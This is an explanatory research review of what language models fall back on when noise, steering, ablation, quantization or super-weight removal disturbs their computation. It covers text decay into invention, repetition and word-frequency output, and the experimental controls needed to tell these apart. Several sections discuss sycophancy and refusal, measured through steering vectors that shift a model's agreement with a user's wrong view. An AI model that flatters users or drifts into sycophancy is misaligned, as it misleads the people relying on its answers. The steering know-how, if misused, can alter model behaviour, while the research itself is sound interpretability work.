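# What language models fall back on when their internal computation is disturbed

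## What counts as a disturbance, and what counts as a fallback?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It makes each prediction through a long series of arithmetic operations on vectors of a few thousand numbers. Engineers and researchers interfere with this computation for several reasons. Quantization and pruning reduce the computing resources a model needs, and steering changes its behaviour without retraining it. Ablation shows what a single component contributes, and adding random noise tests how much disturbance the whole computation can tolerate.

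A language model usually keeps producing text when its internal computation is disturbed. Experimenters have variously reported that this text tends towards agreeing with the user, refusing, inventing facts, repeating itself or running long. A fallback is a behaviour that becomes more common under disturbances that do not themselves encode it. If a model fails in a predictable way, engineers can plan for it. But nobody has yet shown a fallback that holds across models and kinds of disturbance, and much of the difficulty is in deciding what evidence would establish one.

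### From prompt to logits

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, turns each token of the prompt into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, uses vectors of 4,096 numbers and has 32 layers. Each layer has two sublayers. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and the second, a feed-forward network, processes each token's vector separately. Each sublayer adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it. This running total is called the residual stream, and every later layer reads it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the stream after *n* sublayers as the sum of the earlier sublayers' outputs: x_n = h_1 + h_2 + … + h_n.

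After the last layer, the model compares the final token's stream with one stored vector for each entry in its vocabulary. Each comparison yields a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j). The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so anything that shrinks those differences makes the probabilities more even. The model then picks a token, appends it to the prompt and repeats the process, so a small early change can alter the rest of the answer. Post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, changes the stored weights but not this procedure.

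### Ways to change the numbers

A disturbance is any change, other than those produced by training, to a model's activations (the numbers it computes for a particular prompt) or its weights (the numbers it stores).

Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to every coordinate of an activation, usually a new one at each token. If each number has standard deviation σ, the added vector has a length of about σ√d in *d* dimensions, or 64σ when *d* is 4,096, so noise that is small in each coordinate can still be large as a vector. Dropout sets a random fraction *p* of the coordinates to zero and multiplies the others by 1/(1 − p) to compensate. The resulting error is about √(p/(1 − p)) times as long as the activation, so dropping a tenth of the coordinates produces an error about a third as long as the activation.

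A random direction is a single vector that the experimenter draws once and adds repeatedly. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, use the standard method of drawing *d* independent normal numbers and dividing the resulting vector by its length. Because the same vector is added each time, it does not average out when attention pools over many tokens, as fresh noise partly does.

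Quantization and pruning change the weights. Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest available value, and four bits per weight allow only 16 values. Pruning permanently sets some weights to zero, typically those with the lowest importance scores. Both introduce errors in the weights that are the same for every prompt and occur in many layers.

Ablation removes a component or a direction. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) found a direction *d* that separates Chinese from English activations and removed it with h′ = h − ((h − μ)·d)d, where μ is the average activation. This sets the language coordinate to its average, which favors neither language. Without the intervention, Chinese characters made up 89% of Qwen 3.5-2B's answers to Chinese prompts. Ablation in the early and middle layers barely changed that share, but ablation at the last layer reduced it to 17.6%, and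 the model wrote mostly English. Srivastav calls this an English-directed fallback. It is a good example of a fallback because the model switched to English even though the intervention only removed a language preference.

### Dose

Steering adds a fixed vector to the residual stream: h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. The vector *v* is usually the mean activation on prompts that show some behaviour minus the mean on prompts that do not. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves for a simplified transformer that the probability of most tokens rises to a peak as α grows and then falls, and it tests its predictions on eleven language models. A result at one strength therefore does not establish what happens at other strengths.

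α is also a poor measure of a disturbance's size. If the sublayer outputs are perpendicular and equally long, the residual stream grows with the square root of their number, so after 100 sublayers it is ten times as long as after one. Stream lengths differ between model families too. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that the same α can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. The usual remedy is to report the dose as a fraction, ‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖. At a dose of 1, the added vector is as long as the original activation. Rubin and colleagues use doses up to 8, which is a very large disturbance.

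Two pushes of the same size can still disturb a model by different amounts. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measures disruption by KL divergence, which is a measure of how far the next-token probabilities move, on neutral prompts. For a small push of size *c* in direction *v*, the divergence is roughly ½c²·vᵀFv, where the matrix *F* describes how sensitive the predictions are in each direction. Pushes of the same size have the same *c*, but the sensitivity term vᵀFv can differ between directions.

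### Why a random direction misses its target and still does damage

In a model whose vectors have 4,096 numbers, a random push is typically about one sixty-fourth as strong along a direction of interest, such as one that controls refusal, as a deliberate push of the same length. The squares of the coordinates of a random vector of length 1 add up to 1, so by symmetry each square averages 1/4,096. The typical overlap with the chosen direction is the square root of that, a cosine of 1/64 or about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of roughly 89 degrees. Luo and colleagues checked this on 320 random directions in Qwen3-14B, whose vectors have 5,120 numbers. The cosines with their steering vector had a standard deviation of 0.0141, compared with a predicted 0.0140.

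The rest of the network isn't linear, starting with normalization, so a random push can weaken everything the model has computed so far even though it favours nothing in particular. In common designs, each sublayer reads a copy of the stream rescaled to a standard length. A random push at dose ρ is nearly perpendicular to the activation, so it lengthens the total by a factor of about √(1 + ρ²), and rescaling then shrinks the original content by the same factor. The original keeps 89% of its strength at dose 0.5, 71% at dose 1, and only 24% at dose 4.

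Later layers also contain thousands of units that respond sharply once their input crosses a threshold, and a disturbance that shifts every input slightly will push some of them past it. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated activations at an early layer and measured the change near the end of the network. Small rotations had almost no effect, but larger ones produced a steep response, and the most sensitive directions were up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) found that untrained networks lack these flat regions, where small changes have little effect, and that the regions' boundaries sharpen during training. It is still unclear whether the flatness is a form of error correction or a more general learned robustness. Finding no effect at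 a low dose therefore predicts very little about the effect at a higher one.

Attention then carries the disturbance to tokens that were not disturbed directly. Rubin and colleagues pushed on one of nine sentences in networks with random, untrained weights. At dose 8, a simple classifier could identify which sentence had been pushed from a token 256 places after the end of the list with 21.5% accuracy, compared with 10.9% without a push.

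A fallback, in the sense of a drift that random directions have in common, has to come from the non-linear part of the response. Let *B* be the measured behaviour, with slope *g* and curvature *H*, and let *r* be a random unit direction. A push of size *s* along *r* changes *B* by about s·(g·r) + ½s²·(rᵀHr). Averaged over many random directions, the slope term vanishes because *r* and −*r* are equally likely, but the curvature term remains. An experimenter can isolate the curvature term by running each direction with both signs and averaging the two changes.

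### Three explanations for a changed answer

A model may answer "yes" more often when disturbed for several reasons. The disturbance may destroy information, so that the model returns to the rate at which it answers "yes" without any relevant information. The disturbance may itself push the model towards "yes". Or the model may break down, and the scoring procedure may count its broken output as "yes".

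Loss of information is the easiest to mistake for something more interesting. If the correct answer to a question is "no", a model might answer "yes" with probability 0.02 when it has full information and 0.35 when it has none. If a disturbance leaves a fraction *w* of the information intact, a simple mixture gives p(yes) = 0.02w + 0.35(1 − w). The right-hand column below applies the same mixture to a mirrored question, whose correct answer is "yes".

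| Information left | p(yes), correct answer "no" | p(yes), correct answer "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.020 | 0.980 |
| 90% | 0.053 | 0.917 |
| 50% | 0.185 | 0.665 |
| 0% | 0.350 | 0.350 |

Losing information doesn't push the model towards agreement, since "yes" becomes rarer on the mirrored question. A test that used only the first kind of question would miss this and show agreement rising more than seventeenfold. An active push, such as adding 1.5 to the "yes" logit, raises both columns, from 0.02 to 0.084 and from 0.98 to 0.995. Pure loss of information also cannot raise "yes" above 0.35. Real networks need not mix probabilities this neatly. Averaging the logits instead, for example, gives 0.095 at the halfway point, but the end points stay the same and the two columns still move in opposite directions.

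The uninformed rate is also a property of the model, presumably a result of training, so a model that returns to answering "yes" 35% of the time does have a kind of default. This is a weaker finding than an active push, though, and it suggests a different remedy, since restoring the information would remove the effect.

Steering that breaks a model's writing can produce what looks like a very clean result. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered two models while the models wrote stories. A separate language model then marked the main events in each story, and the score was the share of events that changed relations between characters. In a pilot with Gemma-4-31B, steering at one of the higher strengths lowered this share by 23.67 percentage points, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it by exactly the same amount. All 60 stories had degenerated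 into text with no events, which the scoring rule counted as zero, so the share had fallen from its baseline of 23.67% to zero in both directions. Jung and colleagues flagged the degeneration and ran their main experiment on the other model, OLMo-3.1-32B.

The same pilot shows that the length of a push is a poor predictor of damage. A random push of the same length as the destructive one left every Gemma story intact. The destructive push had a length of 0.72 in raw units, while a push of length 27 in OLMo, at the same nominal setting, damaged one story in 60.

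Multiple-choice tests can hide a model's breakdown entirely. Many of them take only the logits of the two permitted answers and convert them to probabilities that add up to 1. The test therefore still returns a plausible percentage when the disturbed model has moved nearly all its probability to some irrelevant token. Free-text grading can also hide breakdown, because a grader that looks only for harmful content will pass gibberish as safe.

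### What a claim about fallbacks needs

Some of the necessary controls follow directly: a dose relative to the activation, several doses, both signs of every direction, mirrored questions, and a check for coherence separate from the behaviour score. Mirrored questions are useful even when the steering vector is chosen deliberately. Luo and colleagues tested vectors meant to make two models answer truthfully when the user is wrong, and paired each question with a version in which the user is right. Scores on the wrong-user questions improved for both models under both scoring methods, but scores on the right-user questions fell in three of the four combinations, which looks more like opposing the user than correcting errors. Rubin and colleagues avoid yes-or-no questions for a related reason, citing earlier evidence that injecting vectors can bias models towards "yes".

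One option for the comparison vector is a norm-matched control, a random vector of the same length, which separates the effect of direction from that of size. Srivastav's language vector cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 0.1%, while a random vector of the same length left it at 86.6%. But random vectors made some of the larger Qwen models drift noticeably towards English, so Srivastav advises judging any vector against the model's background sensitivity.

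Stricter comparisons keep more of the real vector's structure. A label-shuffled control is built the same way as the real vector, except that which example in each pair counts as positive is randomly swapped. This control is often not neutral, since a quarter of the shuffled vectors that Luo and colleagues built had a cosine above 0.5 with the vector they were supposed to control for. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim instead average differences between randomly paired activations from ordinary text. Their control keeps the natural spread of the activations but isn't built from any concept, which makes it a good candidate for fallback experiments. A disruption-matched control scales random directions until they disturb unrelated predictions as much as the tested vector does.

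A random direction is no longer a perturbation without intended meaning once someone has tuned it against the outcome, so the settings have to be fixed before the test. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) searched over layers, strengths and positions to get the best performance. On a multilingual math test, real language vectors scored 65.87 and norm-matched random ones still scored 62.43, because the search could partly adapt even a meaningless direction to the task. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) found that random directions rarely steered models at a fixed strength, but came close to learned ones on several tasks once the strength could vary with the context.

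### Average effects and single directions

Two recent studies used random directions as controls and got results that look contradictory. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) built steering vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. After fixing the layer and strength of 109 interventions, Raj compared each with 20 norm-matched, 20 label-shuffled and 20 disruption-matched directions. The learned vectors moved the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average. The control averages for individual models were all between −0.011 and 0.014.

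In their main experiment with OLMo, Jung and colleagues used a single random direction, perpendicular to the learned one. Over 100 stories per condition, it lowered the share of social events by 6.58 points at the second-highest strength (95% interval 1.92 to 11.16) and by 7.81 points at the highest (2.66 to 12.85). The learned direction had a much larger effect, up to 26 points one way and 33 the other, but seven or eight points is still a lot for a vector with no intended meaning. Their published contrasts imply changes of +1.6, −2.0, −2.8 and −3.1 points at the four lower strengths, so the effect grew with strength, as we would expect of a real effect. However, they used the same direction and random seeds at every strength, so these are not six independent tests, and they call a single direction a limited control.

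Both results can be true. If ten random directions raise a behaviour by seven points and ten others lower it by seven, the average change is zero even though every direction has an effect. *GEMS* (2026) found such a spread when it passed random vectors through its steering procedure in 18 conditions and counted how often the probability of a target vocabulary went up. The average was about 48%, close to chance, but single conditions ranged from 10% to 76%. Testing only one condition could therefore have suggested a strong effect in either direction.

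Raj's averages could also come out near zero for a second reason, which matters more for fallbacks. Raj scores movement in the intended direction, and the 109 interventions include attempts to raise each behaviour and attempts to lower it. If every random push made a model five points more sycophantic, controls for the interventions meant to raise sycophancy would score +5, controls for those meant to lower it would score −5, and averaging them would hide the drift. This scoring suits Raj's question of whether learned vectors do something that random ones don't, but it can barely detect a tendency that random pushes share.

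Luo and colleagues kept the sign fixed and found a shared shift. Their 320 random directions, matched for disruption, moved Qwen3-14B towards the answer that goes against the user's stated view by 26.5% as much as the learned vector did. With so many directions, effects peculiar to any one of them should largely cancel, so this looks like a common response to disturbance, at least for one model, one layer and one set of questions. The shift could still come from lost information. If the undisturbed model leaned towards agreeing with the user, weakening that lean would produce the same shift without pushing the model towards disagreement. Jung and colleagues used only one direction, so it remains unclear whether OLMo's loss of social events is specific to that vector or a result of disturbance in general. Testing the vector's negative and a few dozen other random directions would show which.

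## What happens to the text as the disturbance grows?

A model can agree, refuse or invent things only while it can still write sentences. It therefore helps to know how a disturbed model's language decays, and in what order, before asking which of these it tends to do. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known answer, describing three fallbacks in which a struggling model first makes things up, then fills space with variations on what it has already written, and finally repeats itself word for word. The experiments used questions that the models could not answer and did not disturb their computation, so it is unclear whether internal damage produces the same sequence.

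### An ordering from hard questions

The main test had 95 questions that asked for lists, such as the colours of the Olympic rings, and each had at most 15 correct answers. The prompts asked for 25 answers, so a model had to stop early or write something wrong. Ivgi and colleagues mostly used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. They labelled each item as correct, invented or repeated.

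Stronger models repeated themselves less and invented more. When the test left the length of the list open, repetitions fell from 16.4 to 9.7 as models in the Pythia family grew, while inventions rose from 2.9 to 6.2. On questions about people who don't exist, about 15% of answers from models with under a billion parameters were inventions, compared with over 30% from larger models. Pythia 6.9B mostly repeated itself after its first 2 to 4 billion tokens of pretraining, then repeated less and invented more with further training. Instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with good responses, also shifted models from repetition toward invention. The tuned Llama 3 70B was an exception, giving fewer items of every kind because it often ended the list early or changed the subject.

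The order also appeared within single answers, which typically began with correct items, moved on to invented ones and ended in repeats. For every combination of model and dataset, a statistical test found that the probability of such a regular order arising by chance was below 10⁻⁸. However, the order partly results from the labelling, because an item counts as a repeat only if it has appeared earlier in the answer. If a model simply drew names at random from a pool of 20, its 25th name would be a repeat about 71% of the time, even if the way the model worked never changed. Comparisons between models are more reliable evidence, since the same labelling rule applies to all of them.

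Randomness in the choice of tokens had the opposite effect. When Ivgi and colleagues raised the sampling temperature, which gives less probable tokens a better chance, Pythia 12B repeated less, invented more and gave fewer correct answers. So noise should increase repetition if it makes a strong model work like a weak one, but reduce it if it only makes the model's choice of words more random.

### Word frequencies as the floor

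Suppose a disturbance erases everything a model has computed about the prompt. The best prediction still available is how often each token occurs in ordinary text. If *f* is the list of these frequencies and *q* is a prediction that ignores the context, the average loss (the penalty that pretraining minimizes) is

−Σ f_i log q_i = H(f) + KL(f‖q).

The first term on the right, the entropy of the frequencies, is fixed. The second is the KL divergence between the frequencies *f* and the prediction *q*, which is zero only when the two are equal. Word frequencies are the simplest fallback because using them requires no knowledge of the topic, the user or even the previous word. Falling back on them is also a pure case of returning to base rates, and the model can do it without anything steering it towards them.

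Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found units in the final layer that move predictions towards or away from plain word frequencies. They worked mainly with Pythia 410M because its training text is public, so they could count the tokens. As the model's predictions became less certain, they came closer to word frequencies (KL(f‖q) fell). This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of it is automatic. A confident prediction gives almost no probability to most common words, which makes KL(f‖q) large whatever the model is doing.

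Stolfo and colleagues defined a frequency direction in the space of logits, whose entry for each token is the logarithm of that token's frequency minus the average logarithm. They fixed one neuron at a time to its average activation and measured how much the loss changed, then repeated the measurement while holding the logits' component along the frequency direction constant. For five selected neurons, the effect on the loss was substantially smaller the second time, so much of that effect must come from changing the logits along the frequency direction. They also found this kind of neuron in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

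Surprisingly, raising the activation of one of the five brought Pythia's predictions closer to word frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. On average, the model was already predicting common tokens more often than they occur. This can happen if a model's logits are *c* times the log frequencies, with *c* above 1, because its probabilities are then proportional to f_i^c, where f_i is the frequency of token i. If one token is 10,000 times as common as another, the model rates it 10,000 times as likely at *c* = 1, which matches the frequencies. At *c* = 1.25 the ratio is 100,000, and at *c* = 0.5 it is only 100. At *c* = 0 every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, including code fragments and characters from other scripts.

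Losing the context can therefore have different effects, depending on whether the frequency component survives. If a disturbance removes what the model knows about the prompt but spares that component, the most likely tokens will be "the" and the comma. If it shrinks all the logits together, common words lose their advantage too. Random pushes at the end of the network have some tendency to shrink all the logits, because they lengthen the residual stream and normalization then shrinks its original content. Some neurons in Pythia and GPT-2, called "entropy neurons", use the same mechanism. They write almost entirely into directions that the output step ignores, so their main effect is to lengthen the stream and make the prediction less confident.

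Damage to entropy neurons could also lead to repetition. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sequences of 100 tokens, each followed by an exact copy. The model became confident during the copy, but one entropy neuron was limiting that confidence. When they capped the neuron's activation at its average level from the first time through the sequence, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. A disturbance that disabled this neuron would therefore make the model more confident that a repeated passage should keep repeating. The test used prepared text, so it doesn't show whether this happens when a disturbed model writes freely.

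The text also depends on the decoding rule, so the same internal state can produce failures that look different. When a model has fallen back on word frequencies, greedy decoding repeats its most common token, while sampling produces a jumble of mostly common words.

### Breaking a model with one weight

Setting a single weight in Llama-7B to zero brings the model fairly close to this floor. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found this weight in the feed-forward part of an early layer. Without it, average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A value of 50 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens.) Zeroing the 7,000 largest other weights instead lowered accuracy by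 less than one point.

The super weight produces one enormous activation, which stays in the residual stream through all later layers. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation, they recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

Its removal made stopwords (short function words and punctuation marks) more likely. Over 500 prompts from LAMBADA, a test in which models predict the last word of a passage, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, while the full stop became five times as likely and the comma ten times. In one example, the prompt was a statement that summer is hot, followed by the start of a sentence about winter. The intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

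Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress stopwords, but their results fit a simpler explanation equally well, which is that the damaged model can no longer use the passage's context. The last word of a LAMBADA passage is usually a content word, so an intact model gives stopwords a probability well below their ordinary frequency there. A model that couldn't use the context would give them a higher probability. Distinguishing these explanations would require prompts whose correct next word is a stopword. If the damage actively promotes "the", the probability of "the" should rise even where it was already the correct answer.

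The damaged model's prediction in the winter example is also flat. "The" was the most likely word, but its probability was only 9%. This helps to explain why a model that leans towards stopwords can still write nonsense. *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025) reproduces a reply that Llama-7B gave to a question about condiments after its super weight was removed. The reply consists of punctuation mixed with Greek and Chinese characters.

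Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal in ten models. Five collapsed, with perplexity rising from 13 to 47,951 in OLMo-1B and from 9.5 to 3,543 in Phi-3-mini, and growing without bound in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The other five, including Qwen2.5 1.5B and Gemma 2 9B, showed no measurable effect, and Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal.

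That conclusion goes a bit further than the experiment supports, because the two groups of models received different treatments. For the five models that collapsed, Subramanian and colleagues used the published positions that Yu's team had found by looking for sudden spikes in activations. For the other five, they removed the two weights with the largest values. Yu's team had already shown that removing thousands of large weights has almost no effect, so we would expect removing two to have little effect whether or not these models have super weights. Subramanian and colleagues themselves note that size alone doesn't identify the critical positions.

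Wesel, writing for the company Ceramic, ran a better test by searching for activation spikes in four mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel feed-forward networks ("experts"). All four had spikes and therefore candidate weights, but removing the candidates broke only Qwen3-MoE. The other three kept writing coherently. Some models therefore seem to have no single weight of this kind, or at least none that this search can find. They may still have other weak points. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that many open models of this type depend heavily on a very small number of whole experts.

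Qwen3-MoE also failed in a way the 2024 ordering doesn't include. At ordinary temperatures it often produced nothing, because removing the weights made the end-of-message marker much more likely. Wesel had to raise the temperature to 2 to get any text, and that text was mainly short loops of asterisks, digits or the word "I".

### From bad formatting to loops

Removing a super weight is all or nothing, so it reveals little about the stages in between. Steering is better suited to studying those stages because the experimenter can increase its strength gradually. But most steering vectors carry a meaning, and the effects of that meaning don't count as fallback behavior.

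The format of an answer can be one of the first things to fail. Srivastav steered Qwen 3.5-2B from English towards Chinese while it answered 200 multiple-choice science questions. Moderate steering moved the reasoning into Chinese in 98% of cases and lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 80.5%. Much of this loss came from replies with no valid final choice, and accuracy among the 174 valid replies was 92.5%. Those replies may have been to easier questions, so the figure doesn't prove that the model's knowledge was unaffected. Under strong steering, every reply was in Chinese and none contained a valid answer.

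Factual errors come next, at least in summaries. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered thirteen models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as they summarized dialogues, news articles and scientific papers. They used vectors that changed topic, sentiment, toxicity or reading level. At high strengths, usually above twice the length of the raw vector, the text got worse in two stages. The models first invented facts that suited the steering, such as happy events in a summary of bad news. With still stronger steering, they kept repeating words associated with the vector. Larger models stayed coherent and faithful to the source at strengths where smaller ones did not.

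This is the closest match to the ordering of Ivgi and colleagues in a disturbed model, but the first stage needs a closer look. A human check of 25 summaries per setting, at a strength of 1.5 in either direction, gave these numbers of invented or contradictory statements in Llama 3.2 1B:

| Vector | Steered one way | No steering | Steered the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 10 | 4 | 9 |
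| Reading level | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Sentiment steering more than doubled the errors. But a vector that pushes the text toward good news will produce false good news when the article contains none, so these inventions partly reflect the steering's intended effect. The reading-level vector does not push toward content the article may lack, so the second row is a better test of whether invention is a fallback. There, the rise from 4 errors to 5 or 7 is too small to distinguish from chance. The evidence that invention is a general early stage of damage is therefore weak.

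A similar problem affects the loops. When Braun and colleagues pushed Llama 3.2 1B hard towards toxicity, one summary turned into a swear word repeated dozens of times. The word obviously came from the vector. When they pushed the model hard in the opposite direction, its summary of the same article became "and and and". The vector doesn't seem to have supplied that word, and the text looks much more like a model falling back on word frequencies. This is only one example, but it suggests that the looping and the choice of word can have separate causes.

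### Different models break differently

Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, added vectors for emotions such as calm or hostility to nine models with up to 3 billion parameters. The strength at each layer ranged from 0.5% to 5% of the length of the residual stream vector. Since Jeong added the vector at every layer, the changes accumulated, and they accumulated more in deeper models such as Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, than in GPT-2, which has 12.

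Jeong sorts the outcomes into three regimes. In the "surgical" one, the text changes emotion and stays coherent. In the repetitive one, it collapses into strings such as "contentment contentment". In the explosive one, it becomes incoherent. Jeong compares them by the perplexity of the steered text, as measured by a separate language model. Five of the nine models show the range:

| Model | Perplexity, weakest push | Perplexity, strongest push | Regime |
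|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 29.8 | 52.1 | surgical |
| Gemma 2 2B, base | 29.8 | 5.0 | surgical |
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 60.5 | 19.6 | repetitive |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 14.9 | 1,869.8 | explosive |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instruction-tuned | 40.8 | 958.8 | explosive |

At the same nominal strength, one model family repeats itself, another becomes incoherent and a third stays coherent. Repetition is probably not just the stage that follows invention as the disturbance grows. If it were, the explosive models should have passed through it or be approaching it, and their perplexities in the hundreds or thousands give little sign of either. Jeong attributes the repetition to the limited capacity of models with a billion parameters, but GPT-2 is about eight times smaller and stayed coherent, so size can't be the whole explanation.

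In Qwen2.5, pushes of 3% or more made Chinese words appear in English text, but the words still fit the meaning of the steering vector. Steering towards hostility produced the Chinese for "invade", and steering towards desperation produced a phrase about searching. These Chinese words also limit what one can conclude from Srivastav's ablation experiment, in which a Qwen model that should have answered in Chinese switched to English. Steering caused a change in the opposite direction, so English is not a default for the whole Qwen family.

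### When low perplexity means broken text

The perplexity of Gemma 3's text fell to a third of its starting value as the writing collapsed into loops, because repetition is extremely easy to predict. Suppose another model scores a text of 100 tokens, giving each of the first ten a probability of 1 in 50 and each of the other 90, which repeat them, a probability of 0.95. The perplexity of the whole text is about 1.5. If all 100 tokens had been as hard to predict as the first ten, it would have been 50. A researcher who used low perplexity as a test of fluency would therefore rate the loop as far better writing than the text that didn't repeat.

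Perplexity can refer to two different measurements. Yu and colleagues measured how well the damaged model predicted ordinary human text, and this perplexity rises with damage. Jeong measured how well a healthy model predicted the damaged model's output. This perplexity rises when the output is a jumble and falls when it repeats in a loop. For output somewhere between the two, it may not change at all.

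The ratio of the two perplexities doesn't separate Jeong's regimes either. Perplexity falls more in Gemma 2 2B base than in any other model, from 29.8 to 5.0, yet Jeong classes it as surgical and classes Gemma 3 models with smaller falls as repetitive. The surgical label may well be right, but it has to be based on reading the output.

Counting repetition directly avoids the problem. Ivgi and colleagues divided the number of different tokens in a text by its length. Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens scored about 0.7 to 0.8, while biographies written by the weaker models dropped below 0.5 after roughly 150 tokens. Braun and colleagues counted distinct pairs of neighbouring words, and this count changed before their other measures of text quality at moderate steering strengths. Neither count would catch fluent but made-up text or a jumble of unrelated words, so a study of disturbed models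 needs to measure both repetition and perplexity.

Multiple-choice scores are even less helpful, because they depend only on how the model ranks the permitted answers against one another. When Subramanian and colleagues removed two weights from OLMo-7B, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10 to 42,024, but the model still answered 60.5% of four-way science questions correctly, down from 73.3%. Wesel found the same with Qwen3-MoE, which scored above chance on a multiple-choice exam but could not hold a conversation.

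### Late pushes and constant pushes

Srivastav's language experiments provide the broadest evidence on where in the network steering breaks the text, covering 20 combinations of model and steering direction, each tested at every depth. Strong enough steering in the later layers caused some form of failure in all 20. The median depth at which failure began was about three-quarters of the way through the network. Repetition rose sharply from there on, and token entropy fell in 19 of the 20 cases, so the text became less varied. The last layer was clearly worse than its neighbours in only 12 cases, which suggests that the fragility spans several layers.

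The last steps of a transformer offer a simpler explanation for this repetition than a tendency of disturbed models to fall back on it. If *h* is the final residual stream and αv is the added vector, the model rescales h + αv to a standard length before computing the logits. As α grows, the direction of the rescaled vector approaches that of *v*, whatever *h* was. The logits then approach those that *v* would produce by itself, which are the same at every step and for every prompt. With greedy decoding, which Srivastav used, the model must then produce the same token over and over. Adding the vector a few layers earlier has a similar effect to the extent that the remaining layers don't counteract it.

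Strong, late steering is thus almost mathematically certain to cause repetition. A random direction would also cause it if the direction stayed the same from token to token. Noise drawn afresh for each token should produce a jumble, because it favours different tokens at each step. This argument does not determine how confident the model is while it loops, because that depends on how strongly *v* lines up with particular tokens. In Qwen 3.5-2B, strong late steering towards English gave loops with sharply concentrated probabilities, while steering towards Chinese could give loops without the same fall in entropy.

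There is less evidence on what fresh noise does to free text. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) used Gaussian noise as a routine way to corrupt a model's input, and the outputs were degenerate in 6 of 10 test cases. They included code fragments and HTML tags, as one would expect from a flattened prediction, but also repeated characters. Noise can have a different effect on looped models, which run the same layers several times for each token. In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) report that at high noise levels some of these models write about something unrelated to the prompt.

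### Does one ordering fit?

As the disturbance grows, the text only loosely follows Ivgi and colleagues' ordering, which runs from invention to repetition. Steered summaries do move from invented facts to loops, and larger models withstand more disturbance, as that ordering would predict. But severe damage doesn't always end in repetition, and some of its results don't fit anywhere in the ordering. Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 became incoherent under emotion steering, Llama-7B without its super weight produced scattered characters, and Qwen3-MoE without its own often produced nothing.

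Two quantities seem to explain the changes in the text better than one: how much the prompt still influences the prediction, and how concentrated the prediction is. They can change independently. Strong late steering and the loss of a super weight both stop the prompt from influencing the prediction, but steering usually makes the prediction more concentrated, while losing a super weight makes it very flat. A concentrated prediction that doesn't depend on the prompt produces loops under almost any decoding rule, while a flat one produces loops of common words under greedy decoding and a jumble under sampling. Fluent invention requires a fairly concentrated prediction that still depends on the prompt, but not on enough of it to get the facts right. That would explain why invention appears at lower doses, and why it should be missing when a disturbance flattens the prediction from the start.

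This account is pieced together from experiments with different designs, but it can be tested. As fresh noise increases, KL(f‖q) should fall if models drift towards word frequencies, then rise again if further noise flattens those frequencies. With a fixed vector, the end point should depend on the vector.

For the same reason, none of the steering results can replace an experiment with noise. The pilot by Jung and colleagues showed that even the steering strength at which text starts to break down depends on direction. Repetition also appears in the long reasoning of some quantized models without any added vector, and its cause there may be different.

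## Does a disturbed model say yes more often, or agree with the user?

A disturbed model that can still write sentences might develop a yes-bias, answering "yes" more often whatever the question asks, or it might become more sycophantic, agreeing with the user's stated view at the expense of accuracy. The two are easy to confuse because agreeing with someone usually means saying "yes". They differ when a user writes, "I don't think Canberra is the capital of Australia, is it?" A sycophantic model answers "no", and a yes-biased model answers "yes", which happens to be correct.

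Most of the evidence on yes-bias is a by-product of research on whether models can report changes to their own activations. One group found that disturbing a small model made "yes" more likely on every question they tried, but several others found almost no such effect in larger models.

### Asking a model whether it notices

The standard experiment comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on half of the trials, then asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about. To make a steering vector for each of 50 words, Lindsey took the model's activation when it was asked to talk about that word and subtracted the average for other words. On injection trials, the vector was added to the residual stream from just before the question until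 the end of the answer. At the best layer and strength, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the right word in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one.

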